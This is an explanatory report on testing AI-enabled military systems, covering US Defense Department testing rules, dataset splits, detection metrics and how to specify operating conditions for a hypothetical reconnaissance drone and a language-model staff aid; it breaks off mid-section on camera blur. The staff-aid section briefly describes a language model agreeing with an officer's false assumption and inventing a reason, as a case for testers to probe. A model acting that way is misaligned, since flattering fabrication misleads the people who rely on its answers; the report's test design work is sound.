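# Specifying and varying operating conditions in tests of AI-enabled military systems

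## How militaries test systems, and what machine learning changes

Test and evaluation is the part of military procurement in which testers run equipment under chosen conditions, record what happens, and judge whether it is fit for its purpose. The choice of conditions matters because a result from a quiet range in clear weather may not hold in dust, at night, or against an enemy who hides. This was true of radars and tanks long before machine learning. But machine learning makes it harder to predict which changes in the surroundings will affect a system's performance, so the choice of test conditions matters more.

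One example is an imaginary unarmed reconnaissance drone with a daylight camera and an infrared camera, which records heat and so works in the dark. Software on board examines both video streams and draws a box around anything it classes as a military vehicle. An operator on the ground confirms or rejects each box and reports the confirmed vehicles to a headquarters. To be useful, the software has to mark most of the military vehicles that come into view, avoid marking tractors and delivery vans, and do both early enough for the report to matter.

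### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still changing the design. It measures how the system performs, such as how far away a warm engine shows up in the infrared picture, and finds faults while they are cheap to fix. Contractors and government test teams do this work, mostly in controlled settings where they can vary one thing and hold the rest steady. The results help engineers decide such things as whether to change a lens or retrain the software, and help the programme's managers decide whether the system is ready for harder trials. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the developmental test strategy for one class of major programme and advises the responsible decision-maker on the other programmes the office oversees.

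Title 10 of the United States Code, section 139, defines operational testing as "the field test, under realistic combat conditions" of weapons, equipment or munitions, or of a key component of them, to determine their effectiveness and suitability "for use in combat by typical military users". The definition also includes evaluating the results. Effectiveness is, roughly, whether users can accomplish the mission with the system. Suitability is whether they can keep it running in the field with the maintenance, training and supplies they will actually have.

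People who build a system have reasons to want it to pass, so the United States gives the final judgement to others. According to the National Academies, Congress began requiring reports of operational test results in 1971. The Deputy Secretary of Defense directed the services to assign operational testing to field commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users. In 1983, Congress created the position of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a civilian appointed by the President. The director keeps a list of systems under oversight and reports independently on their tests. The results inform major decisions about whether to buy a system, whether to field it, and what to fix first.

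Most of the practical meaning of "realistic combat conditions" comes from guidance. DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions Guidance 3.0* lists typical operators and maintainers, test articles that represent the production version, adequate representation of the threat, and end-to-end testing where appropriate. In the 2024 instruction, the Department of Defense adds the full range of natural and man-made environments, including relevant extremes, and scenarios that follow the way forces plan to fight. For the drone, this means testing the version that units will receive, not a hand-built prototype, on a plausible mission against an opposing force that moves and conceals its vehicles and interferes with the radio link.

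The instruction requires trained operators, and "typical" means someone like the soldiers who will have the job, with the same training they will get. A company engineer who has watched months of the drone's footage knows which boxes to distrust, so a trial with that engineer at the screen would overstate what a unit could do.

Developmental and operational testing overlap. *DoD Instruction 5000.89* (Department of Defense, 2020), quoted in guidance on human-system integration (Department of Defense, 2023), requires developmental tests in which actual operators run whole scenarios in a controlled environment. These tests are meant to teach developers about the interface early and lower the risk in operational testing. Operational testers may also reuse developmental data, but the 2024 instruction requires them to score it formally and to review it again if later hardware or software changes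 may have affected it. This repeat review is especially demanding for machine learning, because retraining a model changes the system even if the drone looks the same.

### What a trained model changes

In hand-written software, a programmer writes the rules. For example, a drone might sound an alarm when its battery falls below 20% charge. A tester can read that rule, try 19%, 20% and 21%, and be fairly confident how the software will behave at 50% without testing it. Nobody can write a comparable rule for recognising an armoured vehicle from above when it is half hidden under a tree.

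Developers use supervised learning to train a model to recognise vehicles. They show it many images in which people have labelled the vehicles, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, whenever the output is wrong. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that computer-vision models have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward interpretation. A tester therefore cannot read them like a rule written by a person. The guidebook treats AI that consists only of human-written rules as ordinary software, for which standard test methods are enough.

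Testers cannot try every possible input. If an infrared camera produces pictures of 640 by 512 pixels with 256 shades each, the number of possible pictures has about 789,000 digits. Almost all of them are meaningless noise, but no one can list the meaningful ones. Hand-written software can also have an enormous number of possible inputs, but testers can read its rules to see which inputs it treats alike. A trained model has no such rules to read, and a small change in the picture can change its output. Training also involves chance, so two training runs on the same images may produce different models.

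The guidebook concludes that testers can no longer easily generalise from particular tests. Success with trucks at noon and at dusk is some evidence about trucks in mid-afternoon haze, but much weaker evidence than the tests at 19% and 21% gave about the battery alarm. Testing is now closer to a survey, in which a score on a sample of cases holds for cases like those in the sample. How far the score can be trusted depends a good deal on where the sample came from and who had seen it beforehand.

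### The four datasets

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, distinguishes four datasets by purpose, origin and access.

| Dataset | Purpose | Origin and access |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers fit the model to it; no one may use it to evaluate operational performance | Real data, synthetic data or both |
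| Validation | Developers check how learning is going and tune settings | Same population as the training data |
| Test | Developers and testers assess the finished model's capabilities and limits | May come from the same population; both sides share it |
| Independent test | Testers judge how the model handles new cases | No instance in common with the other three; developers do not see it |

The settings in the second row are hyperparameters, such as how long training runs or how large each adjustment is. Developers keep the version that scores best on the validation data, so that score overstates the model's performance. The shared test set gives a less biased estimate, but it may have the same gaps as the training data. For example, if every flight took place over one training area in summer, a test set from those flights contains no snow.

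The independent set is meant to expose this. It must represent operations, allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and mix familiar examples with examples unlike anything in training. The operational test agency, working with a "trusted agent" whom the programme appoints, always withholds the set from developers, and it should grow more comprehensive over time. Programme managers must also give testers the developers' datasets.

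Two difficulties remain even with a well-kept independent test set. One is that the overall score depends on the mix of conditions the testers chose, but doesn't show that mix. Suppose the set shows 1,000 vehicles, 600 in familiar conditions and 400 in unfamiliar ones, and the software finds 93% of the first group and 60% of the second. The overall score is 80%, which describes neither group. If the testers had chosen 800 vehicles in familiar conditions and 200 in unfamiliar ones, the same software would have scored 86%. Reporting a separate score for each group avoids the problem.

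The other difficulty is near-duplicates. Video cameras commonly record about 30 frames a second, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. If someone splits one flight's frames at random between the training and test datasets, no frame appears in both, but the model is still tested on frames almost identical to those it was trained on. Splitting by flight, or better by place and date, comes closer to fulfilling the purpose of the manual's rule.

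Even if the model scores well on all this data, the drone itself remains untested. The manual emphasizes testing the model as part of the whole system, including the people who use it. For example, engineers may have to compress the model to run it on the drone's small processor, and the manual has testers consider how compression affects performance.

### Which rules apply in late 2026

Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024. It focuses on supervised learning, which the department regards as the most mature area for these procedures, and excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward over a sequence of choices), generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until procedures for them mature. The manual therefore covers the drone's marking software, but it would not cover a language model that wrote up the drone's findings or a flight controller that had learned evasive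 manoeuvres by trial and reward. Both would still need operational testing, because Instruction 5000.98 covers defence systems in general, but the manual would give testers no AI-specific procedures for them. DOT&E can approve exceptions to the manual for systems on its oversight list.

None of the core testing documents shows a revision this year. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list from the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses), included Manual 5000.101 without changes on 11 July 2026. The department's *DoW Issuances* listed Instructions 5000.98 and 5000.89 without changes on 5 September. Instruction 5000.98, the newer of the two, replaced 5000.89 only for operational and live fire testing. Instruction 5000.89 is still a basis for developmental testing, and *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), on cyber developmental testing, cites it as authority.

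The main AI document for developmental testers is the February 2025 guidebook. It is advisory, and it leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later releases. As of 24 June 2026, the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* showed no later revision. The Department of Defense (2026) offers a companion guidebook on autonomous systems, dated September 2025, mainly for independent government test teams. All of these rules are American, and British and NATO forces work under their own.

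A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Department of Defense to update its *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), on autonomy in weapon systems, within 90 days and to review it every year, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would manage the risks of any revision that compressed testing. The Department of War's *DoW Directives* still listed the January 2023 text on 13 August, but the 90 days ran out on 3 September, so readers may need to check for a newer version. Congress may also add requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate bill and a less detailed House one, with passage uncertain.

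This dispute does not affect the example drone, because the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The directive could apply if the same software were used on an armed drone, since it covers semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including remotely operated armed platforms.

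### Scoring the drone

Suppose the drone flies for 10 hours over ground where 200 military vehicles come into view. The software marks 170 of them and misses 30. It also draws 40 boxes around things that are not military vehicles. Three figures summarise this:

- The detection rate, which the Department of Defense manual calls recall, is the share of real vehicles that the software marked: 170 / (170 + 30) = 85%.
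- Precision is the share of boxes that were right: 170 / (170 + 40) = 81%.
- The false alarm rate is 40 in 10 hours, or 4 an hour.

The manual also lists accuracy, the percentage of all classifications that are correct, but this measure can be very misleading for this task. If 100 of 10,000 patches of ground in the video contain a vehicle, software that never marks anything is 99% accurate.

Improving one of these figures tends to worsen the other. The software attaches a confidence score to each possible vehicle, and developers choose the threshold above which it draws a box. With a lower threshold, the software might find 184 of the 200 vehicles but produce 120 false alarms, which raises the detection rate to 92% and cuts precision to 61%. The better setting depends on the consequences of missing a vehicle and how many false boxes an operator can clear in the time available.

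Before the flight, testers also have to define what counts as a detection. In video shot at 30 frames per second, a vehicle in view for 10 seconds appears in 300 frames. If the software marks it in 60 of them, the detection rate is 20% counted by frame and 100% counted by vehicle.

The operator's decisions change the numbers again. Suppose the operator confirms 150 of the 170 correct boxes, spots 10 vehicles that the software missed, and lets 4 false alarms through. Headquarters then receives correct reports of 160 of the 200 vehicles, a detection rate of 80%, and 98% of the reports it receives are correct. A developmental test naturally produces the software's figures of 85% and 81%, while an operational test is meant to produce the 80% and 98% achieved with the operator. Those last two figures are specific to that operator, day and workload.

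Precision can change even when the software behaves exactly as before. Suppose the same 10 hours are flown over a quiet sector with only 20 military vehicles, and the detection rate stays at 85% and the false alarms at 4 an hour. The software marks 17 vehicles and draws 40 false boxes, so precision drops from 81% to 30%. An operator who had learned to trust the boxes in the busy sector would now find most of them wrong.

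## What an operating condition is, and where a system is meant to work

An operating condition is anything outside the design of the system under test that can change how well the system performs. The drone was the same in the busy sector and the quiet one, but most of its boxes were wrong in the quiet sector because the surroundings were different. Light, dust, jamming and the operator's workload are all operating conditions. The number of pixels in the drone's camera is not, because the engineers chose it when they designed the drone.

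The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Universal Joint Task List* (1999), a catalogue of the jobs that American forces may have to do, similarly defines conditions as variables of the environment or situation "in which a unit, system, or individual is expected to operate" and which may affect performance. The word "may" suits machine learning, since testers often cannot tell beforehand which variables matter. The word "expected" fits less well, because a dust storm that no planner expected would still blind the drone's daylight camera. It makes sense to count the storm as a condition and decide separately whether the drone has to work in it.

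What counts as a condition also depends on what is under test. If testers run recorded video through the marking software alone, electronic noise in the video is a condition because it comes from outside the software. When they test the whole drone, the camera is part of the system and its noise is a property of the design. Testers therefore have to write down what the system includes before they list its conditions.

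### Factors, levels and control

A factor is a condition that testers treat as a variable, and a level is one of the values they give it. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, O'Brien (2025) uses the example of temperature, with levels of −40°C, 22°C and 52°C. O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the US Army Evaluation Center, keeps the word "condition" for everyday descriptions of these levels, which here are an Arctic winter, room temperature and Death Valley in summer. She notes, though, that American military testers often use "level" and "condition" interchangeably.

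Loose wording causes confusion when two teams both report a "hot" trial, one at 35°C and the other at 50°C. Recording the temperature prevents this. For levels that are not numbers, such as the type of vehicle or the kind of ground, a written description or a photograph serves the same purpose.

Testers can vary a condition, hold it constant or merely record it. In a drone trial, they might vary the type of vehicle on the ground, give every operator the same training, and record the wind. Each choice limits what they can conclude. If every flight takes place at 1,000 metres, height cannot explain a difference between two flights, but the results cover only that height. In free play, where the two sides act without a script, testers set very few conditions. For such trials, O'Brien advises tagging each result with the conditions that applied at the time, so that analysts can look for causes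 afterwards.

Records of conditions matter a good deal when two conditions change together. Suppose the software finds 90% of vehicles at noon and 70% at dusk, and all the dusk flights happened in haze. Testers who had not recorded visibility would probably blame the poor light. A record would let them see that they cannot separate the effects of light and haze, and they could then schedule more dusk flights in clear air. If the software finds 86% of vehicles on those flights, haze probably accounts for most of the drop.

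### Target, sensor and environment

Researchers in automatic target recognition, who write software that identifies military vehicles in images, have their own vocabulary for operating conditions. Much of that vocabulary comes from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a radar programme funded by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory. MSTAR used synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes from many points along an aircraft's path into one detailed image. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) describes the public data as showing ten kinds of vehicle, including tanks and a bulldozer, from every side at a resolution of one foot.

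In *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023), the conditions fall into three groups, which carry over easily to the drone:

- Target conditions are the vehicle's version and configuration. For the drone, a tank with fuel drums on its back or its turret turned sideways would be a change of this kind.
- Sensor conditions include the direction of view, the noise level and the depression angle, which is how far below the horizontal the radar looks. The drone's height and distance from the vehicle belong here too, because whoever flies it chooses them.
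- Environment conditions are the scene and anything that blocks part of the view, such as a tree or a wall.

The same researchers call an operating condition standard when the training and test images come from similar circumstances, and extended when the circumstances differ substantially. For example, *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition* treats a test as standard when the vehicles have the same serial numbers and configurations as in training, even if the viewing angles vary somewhat. Large changes in depression angle, different versions of a vehicle and moved parts such as turrets make the test extended.

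*Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), for example, trains a model on radar images taken at a depression angle of 17° and tests whether it can recognise vehicles at 15°, 30° and 45°. A radar image changes a lot with this angle, because a steeper view alters the pattern of echoes from the vehicle and strengthens the clutter, meaning the echoes from the surrounding ground.

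Whether a condition is "standard" or "extended" depends on how far it is from the training data, not on how common it is in war. For a model trained on images at 30°, 17° would be the extended condition. Snow would be an extended condition for a drone trained only on summer footage, even if the unit that receives it is stationed in the Arctic. Testers therefore need to know what was in the training data to classify conditions this way, which is a practical reason for the rule that programme managers must hand over the developers' datasets.

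Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, saw this dependence as a weakness of recognisers that matched new images against measured examples. They thought such recognisers were limited to the situations in their reference data. MSTAR instead used predictive models of a target's appearance, which the software could adjust to a supposed situation without retraining.

 

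The drone's software also learns from examples. "Constrained" is probably too strong a word for it, because a modern network usually handles some cases unlike its training images. But its developers have no comparable model of a tank's appearance that they could adjust for snow.

Researchers also disagree about where "extended" begins. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, found that many new versions of the standard and extended tests had appeared since the original definitions, which prevented an extensive direct comparison of the algorithms. In the test at 15°, 30° and 45°, for example, 15° is only two degrees from the training angle, so a single average over the three would mix an easy case with two hard ones. A claim that software is "robust under extended conditions" means little unless the reader knows which conditions were tested and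 how far they were from the training conditions.

### Condition descriptors and levels of light

Commanders need a broader vocabulary for describing conditions than radar researchers do. The *Universal Joint Task List* provides measures of performance for each military task and, in a separate chapter, a list of conditions for describing the setting of the tasks users select. It sorts conditions into physical, military and civil environments, and its examples include host-nation support, control of the sea and the composition of a coastline. The naval version, *OPNAVINST 3500.38B* (2007), divides the physical environment into land, sea, air and space. Its military environment includes the mission, intelligence and the threat, and its civil environment covers politics, culture and economics.

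Each condition in the naval list has descriptors in three or more distinct categories. On this pattern, a planner could divide light into four:

| Category | Typical situation | Approximate light on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Sunny day | 100,000 lux |
| Day | Overcast day | 1,000 to 20,000 lux |
| Low | Dusk, street lighting or a full moon | 400 down to 0.1 lux |
| Negligible | Overcast night without a moon | 0.0001 lux |

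Lux is the unit for light falling on a surface. The category names are easy to use in an order or a briefing, and a commander can recognise dusk without a light meter. But the brightest conditions in the "low" category are several thousand times brighter than the darkest, and a camera that works well at the top of that range may show almost nothing at the bottom. A common go/no-go limit for night-vision devices, 0.0022 lux, also falls in the gap between the last two rows. The category name is therefore a useful heading for a test, but the measured value has to go beside it.

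The Joint Chiefs wrote the 1999 list for training and described its conditions as an incomplete, non-binding guide that users could modify. The Joint Staff's *CJCSM 3500.04F* (2011), a later edition of the manual, still had an enclosure on joint conditions. Such a list helps drone testers mainly by covering things the radar vocabulary leaves out. For example, refugees on the roads would fill the video with civilian vehicles, but a tester thinking only about targets, sensors and scenery would probably not include refugees in a test plan.

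### Envelopes, design domains and scenarios

The operational envelope is the set of conditions in which users intend to use a system. The performance envelope is the set of conditions in which testers have shown that it performs acceptably. A brigade might want to fly a drone all year round, by day and night, whenever visibility is at least 2 kilometres. If testers have flown it only between May and September, and only in visibility above 5 kilometres, the performance envelope excludes snow and thick haze. The brigade can ask for more tests, keep the drone on the ground in those conditions, or knowingly accept the risk of flying in them.

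The size of the performance envelope depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Suppose the software finds 92% of vehicles in clear air and 83% in light haze. Light haze is inside the envelope if the brigade needs 80%, but outside it if the brigade needs 90%. A description of the envelope is therefore incomplete unless it states the required performance.

Makers of self-driving cars use a related term, "operational design domain", for the conditions in which they designed a driving system to work. A company might choose mapped motorways in daylight without snow, and program the car to stop safely or return control to the driver in any other conditions. The term describes what the developer intends, whereas an operational envelope describes what the user needs and a performance envelope describes the evidence. A military developer can also define a design domain, but it gives less protection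 in war, because an enemy who learns that the drone struggles with vehicles under trees will park its vehicles there.

A scenario is a particular course of events. For example, four armoured vehicles approach a river at dusk, fog rises while they cross, and ten minutes later the drone's radio link begins to fail. The scenario specifies the value of each condition at each moment, the order of events, and each side's purpose. It follows a single path through the envelope, so success in it is little evidence of success elsewhere in the envelope. Ten scenarios with very different events may cover only a small part of the envelope if they all take place on clear mornings.

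### Failures inside the envelope

In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense contrasts learned models with physical systems, whose performance envelopes are usually easy to describe. An aircraft has a range of altitudes and cruising speeds and a list of permissible weather conditions. An artillery piece has a minimum and maximum range, a required precision and a maximum rate of fire. Inside those limits, performance generally changes smoothly and slowly.

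There are exceptions, but engineers know where to expect them. They know from physics that aircraft and shells can behave very differently near Mach 1, the speed of sound, and from research on human conversation that two-way voice links become much less usable as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. Testers can run extra trials around those values and fewer elsewhere.

Many learned models are so sensitive to small changes in their input that unacceptable performance may appear intermittently throughout the range of conditions instead of only at its edges. The guidebook adds that in most cases no theory predicts where a learned model's equivalent of Mach 1 will be. The department's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* states that testers can comprehensively test a system with a very large number of possible states only when they can describe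 its performance envelope, because that description lets them estimate results between and beyond the points they tried.

The drone has limits of both kinds. One predictable limit comes from geometry. Suppose its infrared camera produces an image 640 pixels wide with a 20-degree field of view. At 500 metres, the image covers about 176 metres of ground from side to side, and a vehicle 6 metres long spans about 22 pixels. At 1,500 metres, the same vehicle spans about 7. Testers can expect performance to get worse as the vehicle takes up fewer pixels, and can choose the distances for their trials accordingly.

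The software finds 90% of trucks at 8:00, noon and 16:00, but only 40% for half an hour around 10:00, when the angle of the trucks' shadows causes the model to miss more of them. This failure could not be predicted from geometry. Tests at only 8:00, noon and 16:00 would support the summary that the drone "works from 8:00 to 16:00", which would be wrong. Flights spread evenly over the eight hours would show an average of about 87%, hardly different from 90%. Testers therefore have to search for such failures deliberately as well as measure the average.

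The guidebook also says that the failures can be hard to describe to users. An operator can remember to distrust the boxes around 10:00 on sunny days, but if the failures depend on some combination of shadow, viewing angle and paint colour, there may be no short warning that anyone could use. The guidebook presents all this as the testing community's current consensus, without failure rates for particular systems, so it provides good reason to look for intermittent failures but no estimate of how many a given model will have.

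### "Operates day and night in all weather"

Requirements often describe the operating envelope poorly. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists requirements that are too broad, too narrow, incomplete, subjective or untestable among the common problems with autonomous systems. A requirement such as "operates day and night in all weather" has several of these faults. It sets no measurable limits on light or weather, and "operates" could mean anything from staying in the air to finding nearly every vehicle.

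Testers can start by replacing each vague word with things they can measure. The levels below are examples. A real programme would base its levels on its intended missions and on climate records for the expected flight locations.

| Factor | Measurement | Example levels | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Lux at ground level | Above 10,000; 10 to 1,000; below 0.1 | Choose the hour |
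| Sun angle | Degrees above the horizon | Above 40; 10 to 20; below 0 | Choose the hour and season |
| Light contrast | Brightest part of the picture compared with the darkest | Even light; patches of shade; deep shade beside full sun | Choose the site and hour |
| Heat contrast | Temperature difference between vehicle and ground | Above 10°C; 3 to 10°C; below 3°C | Run the engine or let it cool, then measure |
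| Visibility | Distance in kilometres | Above 10; 5 to 10; 2 to 5 | Wait for the weather and record it |
| Rain | Millimetres an hour | 0; 1 to 4; above 4 | Wait for the weather and record it |
| Cloud base | Metres above ground | Above 2,000; 1,200 to 2,000; below 1,200 | Wait for the weather and record it |
| Wind | Metres a second at flying height | Below 5; 5 to 10; 10 to 15 | Wait for the weather and record it |
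| Ground cover | Description and photograph | Bare soil; crops; snow | Choose the site and season |

"Day and night" becomes four factors because the daylight camera needs light, while the infrared camera needs a difference in temperature, which can be small at any hour. Light level alone isn't enough even for the daylight camera. Very bright and very dark areas in the same picture can make targets harder to recognise, according to guidance on choosing video equipment from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. A vehicle in the shade of a barn at noon is therefore a hard case, even when the measured light level is ideal.

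The "all weather" requirement is impossible to meet, because if the drone flies at 1,200 metres and the cloud base is at 800, cloud blocks both cameras' view of the ground. The people who wrote the requirement have to decide which weather conditions the software must work in, and perhaps whether the drone may fly lower. A testable version might read: "From 1,200 metres, the software marks at least 80% of uncovered military vehicles and draws no more than 4 false boxes an hour. It does so at any level of light, when visibility is at least 2 kilometres, cloud is no lower than the drone, rain is no more than 4 millimetres an hour and wind is no more than 12 metres a second."

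The last part of that sentence is what the *Universal Joint Task List* calls a standard. It consists of a measure, such as the share of vehicles marked, and a criterion, such as 80%. Without a standard, testers would know from the table where to fly but not how to judge the result.

More precise requirements also have drawbacks, because developers tend to work on whatever the contract measures, and a list of nine factors can leave out a tenth that matters, such as smoke from burning crops. Testers still need some freedom to try unlisted conditions. A requirement can allow for this by naming the whole operational envelope and making the listed levels the minimum that the test must include.

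### When real targets are rare

Sun and rain are clearly operating conditions. The share of real targets among the objects in view is a less obvious one, but it made precision drop in the quiet sector. Suppose the software marks 90% of the military vehicles it sees and wrongly marks 1% of all other objects. This 1% is a share of objects, unlike the earlier false alarm rate of 4 an hour.

If half of 10,000 objects are military vehicles, the software marks 4,500 of the 5,000 vehicles and 50 of the 5,000 other objects. Precision, the share of marked objects that are military vehicles, is 4,500 / 4,550, or about 99%. If only one object in 1,000 is a military vehicle, 100,000 objects include 100 vehicles, of which the software marks 90, and 99,900 other objects, of which it marks 999. Precision is then 90 / 1,089, or about 8%.

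In general, if *p* is the share of real targets, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of other objects that the software wrongly marks,

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With the drone's figures, precision falls below 50% when fewer than about one object in 91 is a target. To bring precision back to 50% when one object in 1,000 is a target, the developers would have to reduce false marks from 1% of other objects to about 0.09%.

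The share of targets is an operating condition because it is outside the drone's design and changes precision. It does not change the 90% detection rate, so whether something counts as a condition depends on which measure of performance the testers care about. Of these two measures, an operator notices precision, because at 8% precision there are 11 wrong boxes for every right one.

Developers often build test sets with plenty of targets because those are the interesting cases. Software can correctly score 99% on a test set that is half vehicles and still disappoint the unit that receives it. Testers can avoid this by reporting *d* and *f* separately and calculating precision for the share of targets that the unit expects. The calculation assumes that both rates stay the same in the new place, which they may not. A valley full of tractors and grain trailers will probably produce more false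 marks per object than a valley full of sheep.

### When the operator is tired

Fatigue is hard to classify because the operator may be inside or outside the system. In a test of the marking software alone, there is no operator and so no fatigue. In an operational test, the system includes a typical soldier at the screen, but the designers did not determine how long that soldier has been awake, so tiredness still fits the definition. The wording of the *Universal Joint Task List* supports this reading, since it covers the situation in which an "individual", as well as a unit or a system, has to operate.

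The operator's state can affect results as much as a change in the software. Suppose the software draws boxes around 85% of the vehicles, and a fresh operator confirms 88% of those boxes. Headquarters then receives reports of roughly 75% of the vehicles from the boxes. If the same operator confirms only 70% of those boxes at the end of a long shift, the figure falls to about 60%, with no change in the weather, the enemy or the model.

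Testers cannot set an operator's tiredness directly, as they can the drone's height. They can control some causes of tiredness, such as hours on shift, hours of sleep and the number of boxes an hour, and measure its effects through reaction times or the operator's own rating. O'Brien suggests factors for human users that include experience, cognitive load in four steps from low to extremely high, and whether the user has less or more time than usual for the task. These are reasonable starting points, but testers need to define "high" load in the same way as "hot" weather.

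Holding fatigue constant can also hide differences between versions of the software. Suppose one version draws 4 false boxes an hour and another draws 40, and the second wears operators out by the middle of a shift. Testers who compare the two using only fresh operators will miss one of the main differences between them. It is better to use shift length as the factor, since the unit decides it. Fatigue can then develop as it would in use, and testers can measure it as one of the results.

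### A language model in the headquarters

A third case doesn't involve weather. The headquarters that receives the drone's reports might have a staff aid based on a language model, which is software that learns from very large amounts of text to produce new text. An officer types a question, the aid searches a collection of orders, manuals and recent reports, and the model writes an answer from what the search returns. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

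The definition applies without alteration. The officer's wording, the documents and the state of the network are all outside the design of the aid, and all of them can change the answers. A test plan might include the following conditions:

| Condition | Example levels |
|---|---|
| Wording of the question | Plain; full of unit slang; typing error in a key word |
| Assumption in the question | True; false |
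| Documents on the subject | Current; obsolete; two that contradict each other; none |
| Form of the documents | Digital text; poor scan; table or map |
| Age of the latest report | 10 minutes; 1 hour; 6 hours |
| Search tool | Working; slow; unavailable |
| Officer's deadline | Longer than usual; usual; shorter than usual |

Most of the rows on wording, documents and deadlines come from O'Brien's tables. For wording, she recommends pairs of questions that differ in one respect, such as the same question with and without a typing error. If the answers differ in quality, testers have good reason to attribute the difference to the error. A pair can also ask about the same fact in both directions, because a model that has learned that A is B may fail when asked what B is.

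False assumptions deserve their own row because many developers train these models using human ratings of their answers, which can push a model towards agreeing with the user. An officer might ask why a company withdrew from a bridge when the company is still there. The correct answer contradicts the officer, and a model with a strong tendency to agree may invent a reason for the withdrawal. A question that the documents do not answer is a similar test, since the model should say that the information is missing.

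Stale data are easier to measure than awkward wording. A column of vehicles moving at 30 kilometres an hour will have travelled 10 kilometres from its reported position after 20 minutes. The aid may summarise the report accurately and still mislead the officer. Testers can ask the same question using reports of different ages and check whether the answer includes the time of the sighting.

Tool outages again raise the question of where the system ends. If the search tool is part of the aid, a crash caused by a fault in the tool's own code is a system failure, while a loss of access to its documents because of jamming or a broken cable is an operating condition. In both cases, testers would want to know whether the aid reports the problem or answers from what the model learned in training. That information may be years old, and the answer is likely to sound just as confident as one based on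 the documents.

O'Brien also treats the answers themselves as a category of factors, where the definition helps to separate conditions from results. Whether an answer requires the aid to combine several documents depends on the question and the collection, so testers can set it as a condition. The answer's correctness and consistency are results. A test plan that lists both as factors risks treating part of the outcome as a cause.

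Earlier questions in the same conversation can influence later answers, because the model receives them as part of its input. O'Brien warns that this breaks the usual statistical assumption that trials are independent. Testers can hold the conversation history constant by starting a new conversation for every question, which removes this source of dependence. But officers in a busy headquarters will keep one conversation open for hours, so the test should also include conversation length as a factor.

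Her lists come from a survey of the literature and do not show how strongly each factor affects a military staff aid. They are still a useful starting point because the Pentagon's AI-specific procedures for operational testing exclude generative AI. Testers of a generative AI staff aid therefore have to assemble their own list of conditions and find out by experiment which ones make a difference.

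## Weather, terrain and time of day

Suppose the drone flies over a valley on a hot, windy afternoon and reports only half of the vehicles there. Haze may have reduced the contrast in the images, the vehicles may have stood among rocks and scrub unlike anything in the training images, or the processor may have overheated and examined fewer frames. Headquarters would receive the same incomplete report in all three cases, but the first problem calls for a better camera, the second for more varied training data and the third for better cooling.

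The environment affects an AI system in three ways. It alters the sensor's signal, presents scenes that were absent from the training data, and degrades hardware such as batteries, processors and radio links. When a drone fails to detect a vehicle, testers can often identify the cause if the drone recorded its raw video and the temperature of its electronics. If people watching the video cannot find the vehicle either, the signal was probably too poor. If they find it at once, an unfamiliar scene is a more likely cause. Missing frames suggest a hardware problem. This is only a rough guide, because software and people rely on different cues and all three effects can occur in the same test.

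### What weather does to the picture

Haze scatters light into and out of the camera's line of sight, so a dark vehicle and the pale ground beside it become more alike with distance. If the haze is even, the contrast that remains is

*C* = *C*₀ × e^(−3.9*R*/*V*),

where *C*₀ is the contrast close up, *R* is the distance to the vehicle and *V* is the visibility, here the distance at which only 2% of the contrast is left. From 1.5 kilometres away, the drone's daylight camera receives 56% of the original contrast when visibility is 10 kilometres, 31% when it is 5 and about 5% when it is 2. A test level of "2 to 5 kilometres" therefore covers a sixfold difference in contrast, and testers who fly mostly at the upper end of it will get flattering results.

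Weather stations usually measure visibility near the ground, but the air between the drone and the ground may be clearer or hazier. Testers can check this by laying black and white panels beside the vehicles and measuring the contrast between the panels in the drone's video.

Weather affects visible-light and infrared cameras differently, so one visibility figure is not enough for both. Thin haze affects an infrared camera less because the particles are small compared with the wavelengths it records, but fog droplets are large enough to block both visible and infrared light. Water vapour also absorbs some infrared, so a humid day can shorten an infrared camera's range even when the air looks clear.

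Wind shakes the camera, and hot ground makes the air above it shimmer. Dust can hang in the air or settle on the lens. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) describes scouts in the Mojave Desert wiping "moon dust" off a drone's lens before a flight. Testers should record the two kinds of dust separately, because airborne dust comes and goes while dust on the lens marks every frame until someone cleans it.

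### Sun, shadow and dusk

In poor light, a camera has to use a longer exposure, which adds blur, or amplify the signal, which adds noise. Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres a second and each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, so a 6-metre vehicle is only 60 pixels long. With an exposure of 1/1,000 of a second, the picture shifts by 2 centimetres, a fifth of a pixel. At 1/30 of a second, it shifts by 67 centimetres, nearly seven pixels, unless the camera turns to compensate.

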